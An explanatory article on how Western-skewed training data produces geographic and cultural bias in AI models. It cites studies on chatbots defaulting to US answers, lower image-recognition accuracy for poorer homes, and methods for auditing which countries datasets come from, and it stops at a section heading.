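# Cultural and demographic bias from Western-skewed AI training data, and its effect on products

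## How a dataset from one part of the world affects users in another

Cultural and demographic bias in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a system works better for some populations than for others, or treats one population's customs as the norm. Developers train most large AI models on text, images and speech from the internet, much of it Western (from North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand). Companies then sell the products nearly everywhere. A voice assistant trained on American speech may mishear a Nigerian customer, and a chatbot may answer a tax question from someone in Jakarta with American filing rules.

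### How developers build a model

An AI model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these a little whenever the model gets an example wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, often with quality filters, which are automatic rules or models that select what to keep. They then pretrain the model. In this first and largest stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For a language model, the kind behind a chatbot, a component called the tokenizer first cuts text into pieces, and the model learns by predicting the next piece. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text.

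Post-training shapes how the model responds. People write sample answers for it to imitate, or compare its answers and mark the better one. Further training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives answers more like the ones people wrote or preferred. Fine-tuning is the general term for such training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and instruction tuning is the kind that turns a text predictor (a "base model") into a model that answers requests. The company then builds a product around the result. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

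Geographic bias can come from both a model's training text and the people who rate its answers. The web pages may come mostly from one group of countries, the raters may live in another, and the customers may live in neither.

### Three problems under one name

Researchers use "cultural bias" to describe at least three different problems. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from that year and found that the term often lacks a concrete definition. One team meant a drop in performance on non-Western material, another meant stereotypes and mismatched values, and several didn't say who the bias harms or how.

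The plainest effect is lower accuracy for some groups. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives an example involving an image classifier, a model that names what a photo shows. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled photos, and was worse at recognizing a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

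A model that lacks information about a place can't provide it to any user, wherever they live. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. An American planning a trip to Addis Ababa would presumably encounter the same gap as an Ethiopian.

A model can also contain a local fact and still default to a foreign one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what color a pumpkin is. They asked in Japanese, and it answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. More data on Japanese vegetables would not obviously help, because the model already contained the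 information.

Values are harder to check than facts about food. Bhandari describes a project covering 22 Arab countries in which researchers counted it as bias when a model suggested drinking alcohol after prayer. Whether such an answer is wrong depends on the reference population, meaning the people the output is compared against, and someone has to choose who they are.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes between which people appear in a model's output, what it can report about cultures, and which values it expresses. Evidence about one of these problems is not evidence about the others. A speech recognizer can have a high error rate on Ghanaian English without expressing any values about family life, and a chatbot that makes no errors about Ghanaian geography can still give advice better suited to people in Ohio than in Ghana.

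### Accurate and still irrelevant

Product relevance is how well a product does what its users need, given their language, surroundings and customs. Accuracy is only part of it. For example, if someone in Madrid asks a chatbot in Spanish for the national emergency number, it might answer "911". The Spanish is fine, and the number is correct for a Spanish speaker in Mexico or the United States, but Spain uses 112.

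*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country or language, such as the drinking age, the currency or the type of electric plug. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages, and no country was named. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses on average. Two countries can share an answer, such as the same drinking age, and these coincidences would account for 26%.

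The count includes responses that gave the correct local answer and added the American one, which happened in 17.5% of cases, so it does not mean that half the answers were wrong. For a user in Seoul who wants a telephone country code, an extra line about +1 is a nuisance at most. In 6.5% of cases, the US answer replaced the local one.

This bias matters more in an emergency. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes tests of how chatbots respond to a person in crisis. Most of the chatbots gave US emergency numbers when the testers had not mentioned a location. Even after the testers supplied one, only just over half gave the correct number.

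### How an average hides a group

Developers often judge a system by a single figure, its average error on a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in training. That figure depends on who is in the test set as well as on the model:

average error = sum over all groups of (the group's share × the group's error rate)

Suppose a system errs 4% of the time for group A and 16% of the time for group B. Group A makes up 80% of the test set and group B the other 20%, so the overall error rate in testing is 6.4%. If the company then launches the product in a country where those shares are reversed, the overall error rate rises to 13.6%, even if the rate for each group stays the same.

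| | Share of group A (4% error) | Share of group B (16% error) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 16% = 6.4% |
| New market | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 16% = 13.6% |

The model is identical in both rows. Its average error has more than doubled because different people are using it.

The test set also affects what developers choose to fix. Suppose the company can halve the error rate for only one group. Halving group A's rate, from 4% to 2%, lowers the test average from 6.4% to 4.8%. Halving group B's, from 16% to 8%, lowers it by the same amount, so the two projects look equally good on the test. In the new market, halving group A's rate lowers the average from 13.6% to 13.2%, while halving group B's lowers it to 7.2%.

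A group that makes up a very small share of a test set has little effect on the average error rate. Suresh and Guttag note that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets for face analysis. At 4.4%, even an error rate of 30% for these women would add only 1.3 percentage points to the average.

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports the error rate separately for each group or country, solves this particular problem but still leaves some guesswork. The table assumes that group B's 16% also applies in the new market, but the group B members in the test may differ from the people who live there. They may be emigrants with newer phones, for example. A test also misses any mistake that its answer key doesn't cover. If the key accepts any real emergency number, the reply to the caller in Madrid counts as correct.

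### Too few examples, or labels that do not fit

A gap like the one between 4% and 16% can have two quite different causes, and they call for different repairs.

A familiar problem is that some groups have too few examples in the training data. Training lowers the average error over all the data, so a group with a small share has little influence on the model's weights. Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even when the sample accurately represents the population. A minority that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of that sample, and the model may still be less reliable for that group. A sensible remedy is then to collect extra examples from the group, so that its share of the data exceeds its share of the population.

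Adding examples helps much less when the labels or categories do not fit the group. A label is the answer attached to a training example, and it often stands in for what the developer wants to know. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She adds photos of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves. Her co-worker is predicting which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and his model gives women lower scores. He also adds more examples of women, but the scores do not change. His labels record the raters' opinions, so if the raters undervalued women, the new examples repeat that mistake.

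In a 2025 study summarized by Bhandari, Rao and colleagues had language models evaluate transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. The models scored the Indian candidates significantly lower because of linguistic style, favoring varied vocabulary and complex sentences. Changing the names to signal a different caste or religion did not by itself trigger bias. Scoring more Indian transcripts by the same criteria would presumably show the same gap between Indian and British candidates.

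The same measurement can mean different things in different populations. Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between men and women. Suresh and Guttag argue that a single model for predicting diabetic complications is therefore unlikely to be the best for any group, even if the training data represent all groups equally.

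The causes can also occur together. ImageNet has few photos from Pakistan, and adding wedding pictures would help only if the people labeling them can recognize the groom.

### WEIRD people and the word "Western"

These calculations require dividing people into groups, and the groups in this research tend to be coarse, such as Western and non-Western, or WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) and everyone else. The term WEIRD comes from psychology, where it described the narrow range of people used as experimental subjects.

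*The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) cited a count of the subjects of studies in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. About 96% came from Western industrialized countries, a group that included Israel and all of Europe and held 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the final version in 2010 as *The weirdest people in the world?*

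"The Weirdest People in the World?" criticized psychologists for generalizing from Western samples to all humans, and argued that those samples were also unusual. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, the largest effect in any of the 16 societies compared. San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. A narrow sample might have misled researchers less if it had come from the middle of the human range.

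According to the entry on WEIRD in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more than 90% of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries. The entry also reports that the people who coined the term never meant it as a scientific category. They warned that sorting the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is like discovering penguins and then classifying all other animals, including cobras and robins, as "non-penguins".

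The label "Western" also hides differences within and between countries. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses, who are a poor guide to Americans in general. People in the same country also differ by class and income, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model asked for a restaurant may fail to suggest any in poorer areas. Western countries are also represented unequally. When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked their questions in English, the models' answers over-represented the United States and under-represented Australia and New Zealand, as well as South Africa, so a user in New Zealand may get an American answer.

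### The usual explanation

The common explanation for these problems is that the origin of a model's training data determines its bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly links models' stronger performance in English to the predominance of Western sources in training data. Dhingra, however, attributes models' convergence on WEIRD values only partly to skewed data and uneven participation in the internet.

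If this explanation is right, a model should fail more often for countries that are underrepresented in its training data, and adding data from those countries should reduce the failures. Both predictions should hold for the values a model expresses as well as for how it interprets photographs.

Some findings don't fit this account neatly. GPT-4o could report the color of Japanese pumpkins but still gave the American color first. A fair reply is that orange pumpkins probably appear far more often in the training data, and the model defaults to the more common color.

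Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In every model family they tried, the tuned version leaned more strongly toward US answers. The two versions share their pretraining, so the origin of the pretraining data cannot by itself explain the difference. The researchers suspect that tuning teaches models to be helpful by listing several possible answers, which regularly include the American one. But the people who wrote the sample answers and rated the replies for tuning also came from particular countries, and the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of a general push toward longer, more inclusive lists.

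## Recognizing and generating images of other countries

Photographs of household objects offer a simple test of whether the origin of training data determines a model's bias. Each object usually has a correct label, so researchers can count the model's errors and compare them by country.

### The Dollar Street test

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world, such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes. Each photo is labeled with the household's country and its monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used the collection to test the image-recognition services that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai offered in February 2019, and a sixth model trained only on public data. The collection then covered 264 homes in 54 countries, and the researchers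 kept 117 kinds of object.

Each system returned a ranked list of labels for a photo. Human judges, all in the United States, counted the answer as correct if any of the first five labels matched the object's name.

Accuracy was about 10% lower for objects in homes with incomes below $50 a month than in homes with incomes above $3,500, and all six systems showed this pattern. (The paper's introduction mistakenly reports a lower "error rate" for the poorest homes.) Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher for objects in American homes than in homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

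For a photo of soap from a Nepali home with an income of $288 a month, Microsoft's service returned "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". The first label from each of the other five systems was also "food". For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, most of the labels were for bathroom items, such as "sink", "faucet" and, from IBM, "soap dispenser".

### Why the systems failed

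Some objects, such as dish soap, look different from one country to another, and so do their surroundings. A model learns from the whole photo, so if nearly every toothbrush in its training data lies beside a sink, it learns to use the sink as evidence of a toothbrush. It may then fail to recognize a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

These differences cause errors when the training data leaves out the other versions. DeVries and colleagues identified where some of the photos in three popular training collections, including ImageNet, were taken, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia.

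Relying on English made the problem worse, because the people who built such collections usually started from a list of English nouns and searched the web for photos tagged with those words. These searches missed photos tagged only in Hindi, and any object with no English name was not on the list. The researchers also searched the photo site Flickr for English nouns and for their Hindi translations, and the two sets of pictures were visibly different.

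Some of the measured gap may come from Dollar Street's labels, which sometimes name an object by its use. In a poorer home, the label "refrigerator" can refer to pots and pans used to keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" is then marked wrong, although many people would give the same answer.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators disputed the label on 18.1% of the photos they examined. The researchers then showed the disputed photos to people in several countries. People from the photo's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time, so local knowledge made little difference and many of the labels were doubtful.

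The main aim of the study was to find out which visual differences go with the errors. For each kind of object, the researchers chose three reference photos, generally the ones that a standard model had named correctly with the most confidence. Annotators compared about 14,000 photos with these references and marked which of 16 factors set each one apart, such as color, pose or texture. For each factor the researchers then calculated an error ratio:

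error ratio = (share of misclassified photos with the factor − share of all photos with the factor) / share of all photos with the factor

For CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, texture was 88% more common as a factor among the errors than overall, and partly hidden objects were 76% more common. In low-income homes, the factors most closely tied to errors were texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting, while in high-income homes the main one was small objects.

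Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. Training a model on many photos of the same kind of object did not help much either. This fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity, since a model trained on a thousand similar sofas may still not recognize one that looks different.

The reference photos were ones a model recognized easily, so photos unlike them were always likely to be harder. The results are more informative about which differences matter. Gustafson and colleagues checked one of these, texture, by comparing an ordinary model with a version trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photos with unusual texture, that version's accuracy was 29.3%, against 25.2% for the ordinary one. The gain over all photos was only 0.8 percentage points, partly because annotators had marked texture as a difference in just 10.2% of low-income photos and a smaller share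 of the others.

### Paying people for ordinary photographs

Changing the training data is the direct way to test its effect. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains 61,940 photos of 40 kinds of object from six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. These regions do not divide neatly into Western and non-Western, because most of the photos from the Americas come from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and Europe includes Romania.

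The researchers paid more than 4,500 people, through a company called Appen, to take new photos instead of collecting existing ones from the web. They asked for unfiltered photos of a single, clearly visible object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. The wording of the request also affected what people sent, since too few submitted photos of stoves until the researchers explained that any cooking surface would count.

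Photos taken on request differ from scraped ones because people tend to upload pictures of attractive or unusual things, and rarely of ordinary ones such as a dustbin. The stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet, and more of them have only one or two burners. A simple classifier distinguished GeoDE photos from those in an older, web-scraped collection 96.3% of the time, although the two also differ in their mix of objects and regions.

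CLIP correctly named 85.8% of the European objects and 78.7% of the African ones. Its accuracy varied much more for some objects, such as stoves, which it named correctly 95% of the time in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. It also often labeled Asian houses as religious buildings.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then retrained the last layer of a model twice, each time with 38,353 photos. One training set came entirely from ImageNet, and the other included 29,820 photos from GeoDE.

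| Test photos | ImageNet only | Mostly GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| GeoDE, all six regions | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street, 13 kinds of object | 60% | 69% |

The accuracy gap between European and African photos shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. But accuracy on European photos also rose by 20 points, so much of the improvement probably came from learning what ordinary photos taken on request look like. Dollar Street is a fairer test, because other people took those photos in a different way. Accuracy there rose by 9 points on average, though it fell for a few objects, including dustbins and stoves.

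The researchers added GeoDE photos from one region at a time to separate the effect of geography from that of photo style. Accuracy rose in Europe too, but it rose more in the region that supplied the photos. This is good evidence that the origin of the data matters for recognizing objects. Accuracy was still rising when the photos ran out, so more photos would probably have raised it further.

The obstacle is cost. Each photo cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time, so replacing the 1.2 million photos in ImageNet at that price would cost about $1.3 million.

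### Newer recognition models

Dollar Street has since grown to 38,479 images from 63 countries, covering households with incomes from about $27 to $19,671 a month, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023). *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) sorts the households into three income groups by rounding log(income)/3 to the nearest whole number. If the logarithm is natural, the cutoffs are about $90 and $1,800 a month.

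*DINOv3* (2025) gives results on this kind of test for a vision model from Meta and two older ones.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

The accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes narrowed from 26.9 points with SEERv2 to 21.3 with DINOv3. However, SEERv2 made 3.0 times as many errors on low-income homes as on high-income ones, and DINOv3 makes 3.3 times as many. The error rate fell for both groups, but it fell proportionally slightly more for high-income homes.

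The figures for Africa and Europe partly reflect differences in income. None of the European photos that Gustafson and colleagues labeled came from a low-income home, while more than half of the African ones did.

Adding languages to the training data has not closed the gap either. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a Google vision-language model trained on a mix of English and multilingual data, partly to improve its coverage of other cultures. For one model size, accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. (This test was harder than the one in the table, so the scores are not comparable.) But when the developers broke the results down by income and region, they saw little or no benefit over the previous version. They had also changed the training method, so the effect of the extra languages cannot be isolated.

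*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models will perform on unfamiliar data, also includes a Dollar Street test. Better models were more accurate at every income level but gained more points on richer homes. In the Meta results, the poorest group gained most. The results probably differ because of the choice of homes. The *STAMP* sample runs from $210 to $1,841 a month, so nearly all of it would fall into Meta's medium group.

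The income gap from 2019 therefore remains, at least in models up to 2025. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are components that developers build into products, so their scores do not measure the error rate of a finished chatbot that accepts photos.

### Finding a bus and naming it

A driving system must outline every vehicle and person in a busy street and classify each one. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) measured these two abilities separately in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*.

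Researchers tested six models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from Germany and neighboring countries, on 10,547 images from six continents. The score was the area shared by the model's outline and the true outline, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect outline scores 1, but an outline with the wrong name scores 0 even if it fits perfectly.

The researchers then merged similar classes and scored the models again. With cars, buses and trucks in one class, a bus that the model had outlined correctly but called a car got its points back. These are the results for one of the models:

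| Object | Europe, exact name | Europe, merged classes | Africa, exact name | Africa, merged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The model could find African buses almost as well as European ones, but it mislabeled them because many were minibuses that look like large European cars or vans. Motorcycles were harder, and merging the motorcycle and bicycle categories recovered only some of the lost performance, leaving a clear gap. Cars and people showed little difference even before any categories were merged.

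For a driving system, mistaking a minibus for a car is less dangerous than missing it, because the vehicle can still brake. But the system may predict the minibus's next move badly if it does not expect a "car" to pull over for passengers. Nair and colleagues suggest using broader labels, such as "four-wheeler", when a company uses a European model abroad without retraining it. Broader labels avoid false precision but discard information. A single label for motorcycles and bicycles, for example, would ignore that motorcycles can go much faster.

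Wealth does not explain these results well. The same model scored 0.28 on buses in North America and 0.40 on buses in South America. The study also cites earlier work in which models trained on German streets did 36% worse in the United States, where cars have different sizes and shapes. Differences from the training data seem to matter even between two rich Western countries.

The African figures are rough because they come from 154 images containing 80 buses. The models were also research models with a small training set, so their scores are weak evidence of how a commercial self-driving car would perform in Lagos.

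### Images with no country in the prompt

Unlike a recognition model, which labels an existing photo, an image generator has to supply details the prompt leaves out, such as which country "a house" is in.

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate images generated by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The prompts used ten common nouns, including house, road, wedding and kitchen. Half of the prompts named the participant's country, and the other half named no country. Each participant rated 80 images from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected the participant's surroundings.

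| Participants' country | No country in prompt | Country in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

"Western" is a poor description of this default, since Germans and New Zealanders gave lower scores than Indians did. The scores did not correlate with income per person (−0.03) but correlated fairly strongly with population (0.64), perhaps because populous countries supply more of the training photos. However, the researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries and found enough participants in only 27, few of them poor, so they could have missed a link with income.

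More recent generators still lean toward the United States. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models with prompts for six countries and with prompts that named none. In a software comparison, images from the prompts that named no country most resembled the American ones. The result hardly varied between models, even for Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test included no European country, so the results do not show whether the default is American or more broadly Western. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), however, participants from Mexico, Switzerland and Ireland complained specifically of "Americanisation".

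### Images of a named country

Adding the country to the prompt is an easy remedy. In the 27-country survey, it raised the average score by 1.1 points, with gains of 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

Naming a country in a prompt can also bring out a stereotype. For *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 images of ten everyday things in 16 countries, using four open models released between 2022 and 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how wealthy each scene looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries shown, though this check left out Nigeria and Turkey. Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria, and paved in 85% of the American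 ones.

Nigeria is poorer than Japan, so a lower average is not an error in itself. The lack of variety is easier to criticize. The researchers measured it with a diversity score:

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (number of possible answers − 1)

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a house is stone or brick, an even split scores 1 and a 99-to-1 split scores about 0.08. Of the Egyptian houses one model generated, 99% were stone.

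A low score can be accurate if a country's houses really are alike, so it helps to compare generated images with real photos. The real photos in GeoDE scored 0.60 for variety in the appearance of objects, against 0.44 for the generated images. The newer generators made better-looking images, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.45, while the oldest of the four scored 0.51. Rich countries were affected too. Across all the measures, images of Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the least varied, along with those of India.

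Image generators often depict everyday customs inaccurately. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people from ten countries to rate generated images of customs such as greetings, family meals and religious ceremonies. The prompts usually named or implied the country. In 44% of the ratings, something was missing or wrong. Two commercial generators did best. OpenAI's GPT-Image averaged 0.85 and Google's Imagen 3 averaged 0.79, where 1 means a complete match. The two open models averaged 0.66 and 0.63.

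In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two-thirds of the complaints were about something specified in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, most were about details that weren't in the prompt but that a local person would expect. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding might show the couple without the sacred fire or the priest. Users can add such details to the prompt only if they know the custom, and those who don't may never notice the mistake.

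Treating a country as a single category can also hide differences within it. In focus groups held in South Asia for *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), prompts for "Indian food" returned only dishes that participants associated with North India. In *Back to the Communities*, two French-speaking Swiss raters thought an image of "a person in Switzerland" fitted the prompt well, while a German-speaking rater gave it the lowest possible score.

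Users can also try to correct an image by asking for changes. *Exposing Blindspots* tested this with five rounds of edits, each asking the model to make the picture represent a particular country. Raters from those countries judged that the images generally got worse. A standard automatic score for how well an image matches its prompt stayed level or rose slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline.

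## Measuring which countries training data comes from

Recognition models became more accurate for a region after researchers added photos from it, so developers have a practical reason to find out which regions their data leaves out. But web pages and photos rarely carry a country label. Auditors have to infer the country from clues such as a web address or a place name, and these clues often indicate different countries.

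### One page, three countries

Suppose a Norwegian blogger writes in English about a market in Nairobi. Her blog has a .com address, and the company that hosts it keeps its servers in the United States. Where a page is hosted, who wrote it and what it depicts are three different facts, and here each points to a different country. Six common audit methods would give these answers:

| Method | Clue | Country for this blog |
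|---|---|---|
| Web domain ending | ".com" | None |
| Server location | Network address of the host | United States |
| Dataset creators | Headquarters of whoever compiled the dataset | Depends on the compiler |
| Names in the text | "Nairobi" | Kenya |
| Photo coordinates | GPS position stored with the photo | Kenya |
| Caption | Place name in the text beside the photo | Kenya, if the caption names a place |

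None of these methods identifies Norway as the source, so an auditor who reports that 4% of a dataset is "African" may be counting visitors' accounts of Africa as well as Africans' own.

### Web addresses and servers

The ending of a web address is the easiest clue to which country a page comes from. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, used it to sort pages from 2014 to 2017 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies text for most large language models. They assigned .ca pages to Canada, for example. They excluded endings that don't indicate a country, such as .com, and country endings that mostly serve other purposes, such as .tv, which belongs to Tuvalu.

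Eastern Europe accounted for 27.4% of the 16.65 billion words that remained, but only 2.4% of the world's population. The United States and Canada together accounted for 1.4% of the words and 4.8% of the population. This twentyfold difference in words probably reflects domain names more than the amount of text each region has online, since American sites mostly use .com, while Estonian sites, for example, make heavy use of their country's domain.

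The method also discards most of the data. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that .com pages accounted for between 60.1% and 77.5% of the documents in five large collections of English text and captions. Many of these pages are on platforms with users all over the world. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, wikipedia.org and google.com among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl. A .ke page probably comes from someone in Kenya, so the method is useful for collecting Kenyan text but poor for comparing Kenya with the United States.

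Looking up a server's location identifies a country even for .com addresses. Elazar and colleagues took 100,000 random web addresses from each of the same five collections and looked up each host's country in a commercial database. Most hosts were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries, partly because the collections had been selected for English text.

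Companies rent servers abroad, and a large site may keep copies of its pages in several countries. In LAION-2B-en, a collection of images with English captions, about 6% of the entries came from cdn.shopify.com, which stores pictures for online shops. A shop in Lagos that used this service could easily be counted as American.

A list of known publishers identifies an article's country more reliably. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched the web domains in FineWeb, a large training collection drawn from Common Crawl, against a list of state media outlets and found 118 million articles whose publisher's country is known. But state media are a small and unusual part of the web, and someone would have to compile a similar list for every other kind of publisher.

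Dunn and Adams also collected tweets posted near 10,000 cities, which gave them a second map of where online text comes from. The country-by-country correlation between the two maps was only 0.05. They concluded that websites and Twitter represent different populations. But some of the mismatch may come from dropping .com pages, since North America had 8.5% of the words on Twitter.

### Who compiles the datasets

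Another approach is to identify the organizations that turn raw material into training datasets. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) recorded the organizations behind nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024, and the country where each organization has its headquarters.

They summarized the result with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For n countries, where country i has an amount of data xᵢ:

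G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2 × n² × average amount)

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. The coefficient is 0 if every country has the same amount, and it approaches 1 if a single country has nearly all the data. If four countries have 70, 10, 10 and 10 hours of speech, the differences add up to 360, and the coefficient is 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45.

The coefficient for the real datasets was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The number of countries with at least one dataset has grown every year, but none of the three coefficients has changed significantly since 2013. New countries have contributed small datasets, while the largest producers' output has kept growing.

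A high Gini coefficient shows that the data is concentrated in a few countries, but not which ones. It would stay the same if the United States and Uganda traded places. The shares by continent are the evidence for a Western skew. Organizations in North America and Europe (including Eastern Europe) produced 93% of the text, 61% of the hours of speech and 60% of the hours of video. Organizations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of each.

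These figures describe the datasets' compilers, who may live far from the people in the data. Asian organizations account for 39% of the speech, mostly because of YODAS, a dataset of YouTube speech whose speakers could be anywhere. Compilers still influence the data by choosing what to include and how to label it. The text figures cover only post-training datasets, so the 0.92 does not apply to the web pages used in pretraining.

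### People and places in the text

Auditors can also look at what a text is about. In *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021) used software to find the names of people, places and organizations in a dataset and match each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used the entry to link each name to one or more countries. A person counted toward their countries of birth, death and citizenship, so Albert Einstein counted toward both Germany and the United States. An organization counted toward the countries of its location and headquarters.

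In a Swahili dataset built from local sources, only about 17% of the names belonged to the main Swahili-speaking countries, such as Tanzania and Kenya. The United States and Western Europe were over-represented. Local writers can produce this skew, because a Tanzanian newspaper that covers an American election adds to the American count.

The method works well for comparing datasets of the same kind. Faisal and colleagues examined four sets of questions used to test language models. In Natural Questions, a set of real English searches on Google, 80% of the names belonged to countries where many people speak English. In MLQA, which is based on Wikipedia articles, 53% did. MLQA also includes translations of its English questions into six other languages, so its German questions are about the same places as the English ones. A good score on them is weak evidence of how well a system would answer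 the questions Germans ask.

In all four sets, the size of a country's economy was a better predictor of how often the country appeared than its population, land area or distance from the language's home countries. Economic size explained 51% to 56% of the variation, compared with 27% to 40% for population.

Many texts have no useful names, and the software is less reliable in languages with little training data. Precise locations are even rarer. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to search about 120,000 pages for coordinates or street addresses, and checked its answers by hand. They estimate that 18.7% of pages contain at least one of these. They did not count passing mentions of cities or landmarks, so the share of pages that name a place must be higher.

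### Coordinates and photographers

Many phones store a GPS position with each photo, which is good evidence of where it was taken. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that groups images by coordinates or region labels and compares the groups. The researchers tried it on a large Flickr collection with images from 196 countries. Relative to population, the United States had far more photos than most other countries, and Africa had very few.

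They also estimated whether locals or visitors had taken the photos, treating tags in a language other than the country's own as a sign of a visitor. By this measure, visitors took most of the photos in about 47% of the countries, especially in developing regions.

The language of a photo's tags is a rough guide to whether the photographer is a local or a tourist. A British tourist in Kenya, where English is an official language, could be counted as a local, while a Thai photographer who writes English tags to reach more viewers would be counted as a tourist. Wang and colleagues also compared the two groups' photos automatically and found no notable difference in how they portrayed a country. Tourists may not have distorted how this collection portrays countries much, or the software may have missed the distortion.

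Coordinates can also reveal gaps within a single city. In a set of driving images from New York, the wealthiest fifth of postal areas had many more images per square mile than the rest, and more per resident.

### Finding the country in a caption

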